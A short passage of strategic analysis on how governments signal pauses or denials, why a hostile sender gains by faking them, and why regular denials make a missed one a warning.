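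A believed pause or denial is the most reassuring notice, because it can lower the receiver's estimates of both the sender's hostility and its progress. For the same reason, a hostile sender gains most by faking one. Once a government issues denials regularly, any missed denial becomes a warning, so it should be fairly sure it can keep them up before it starts.
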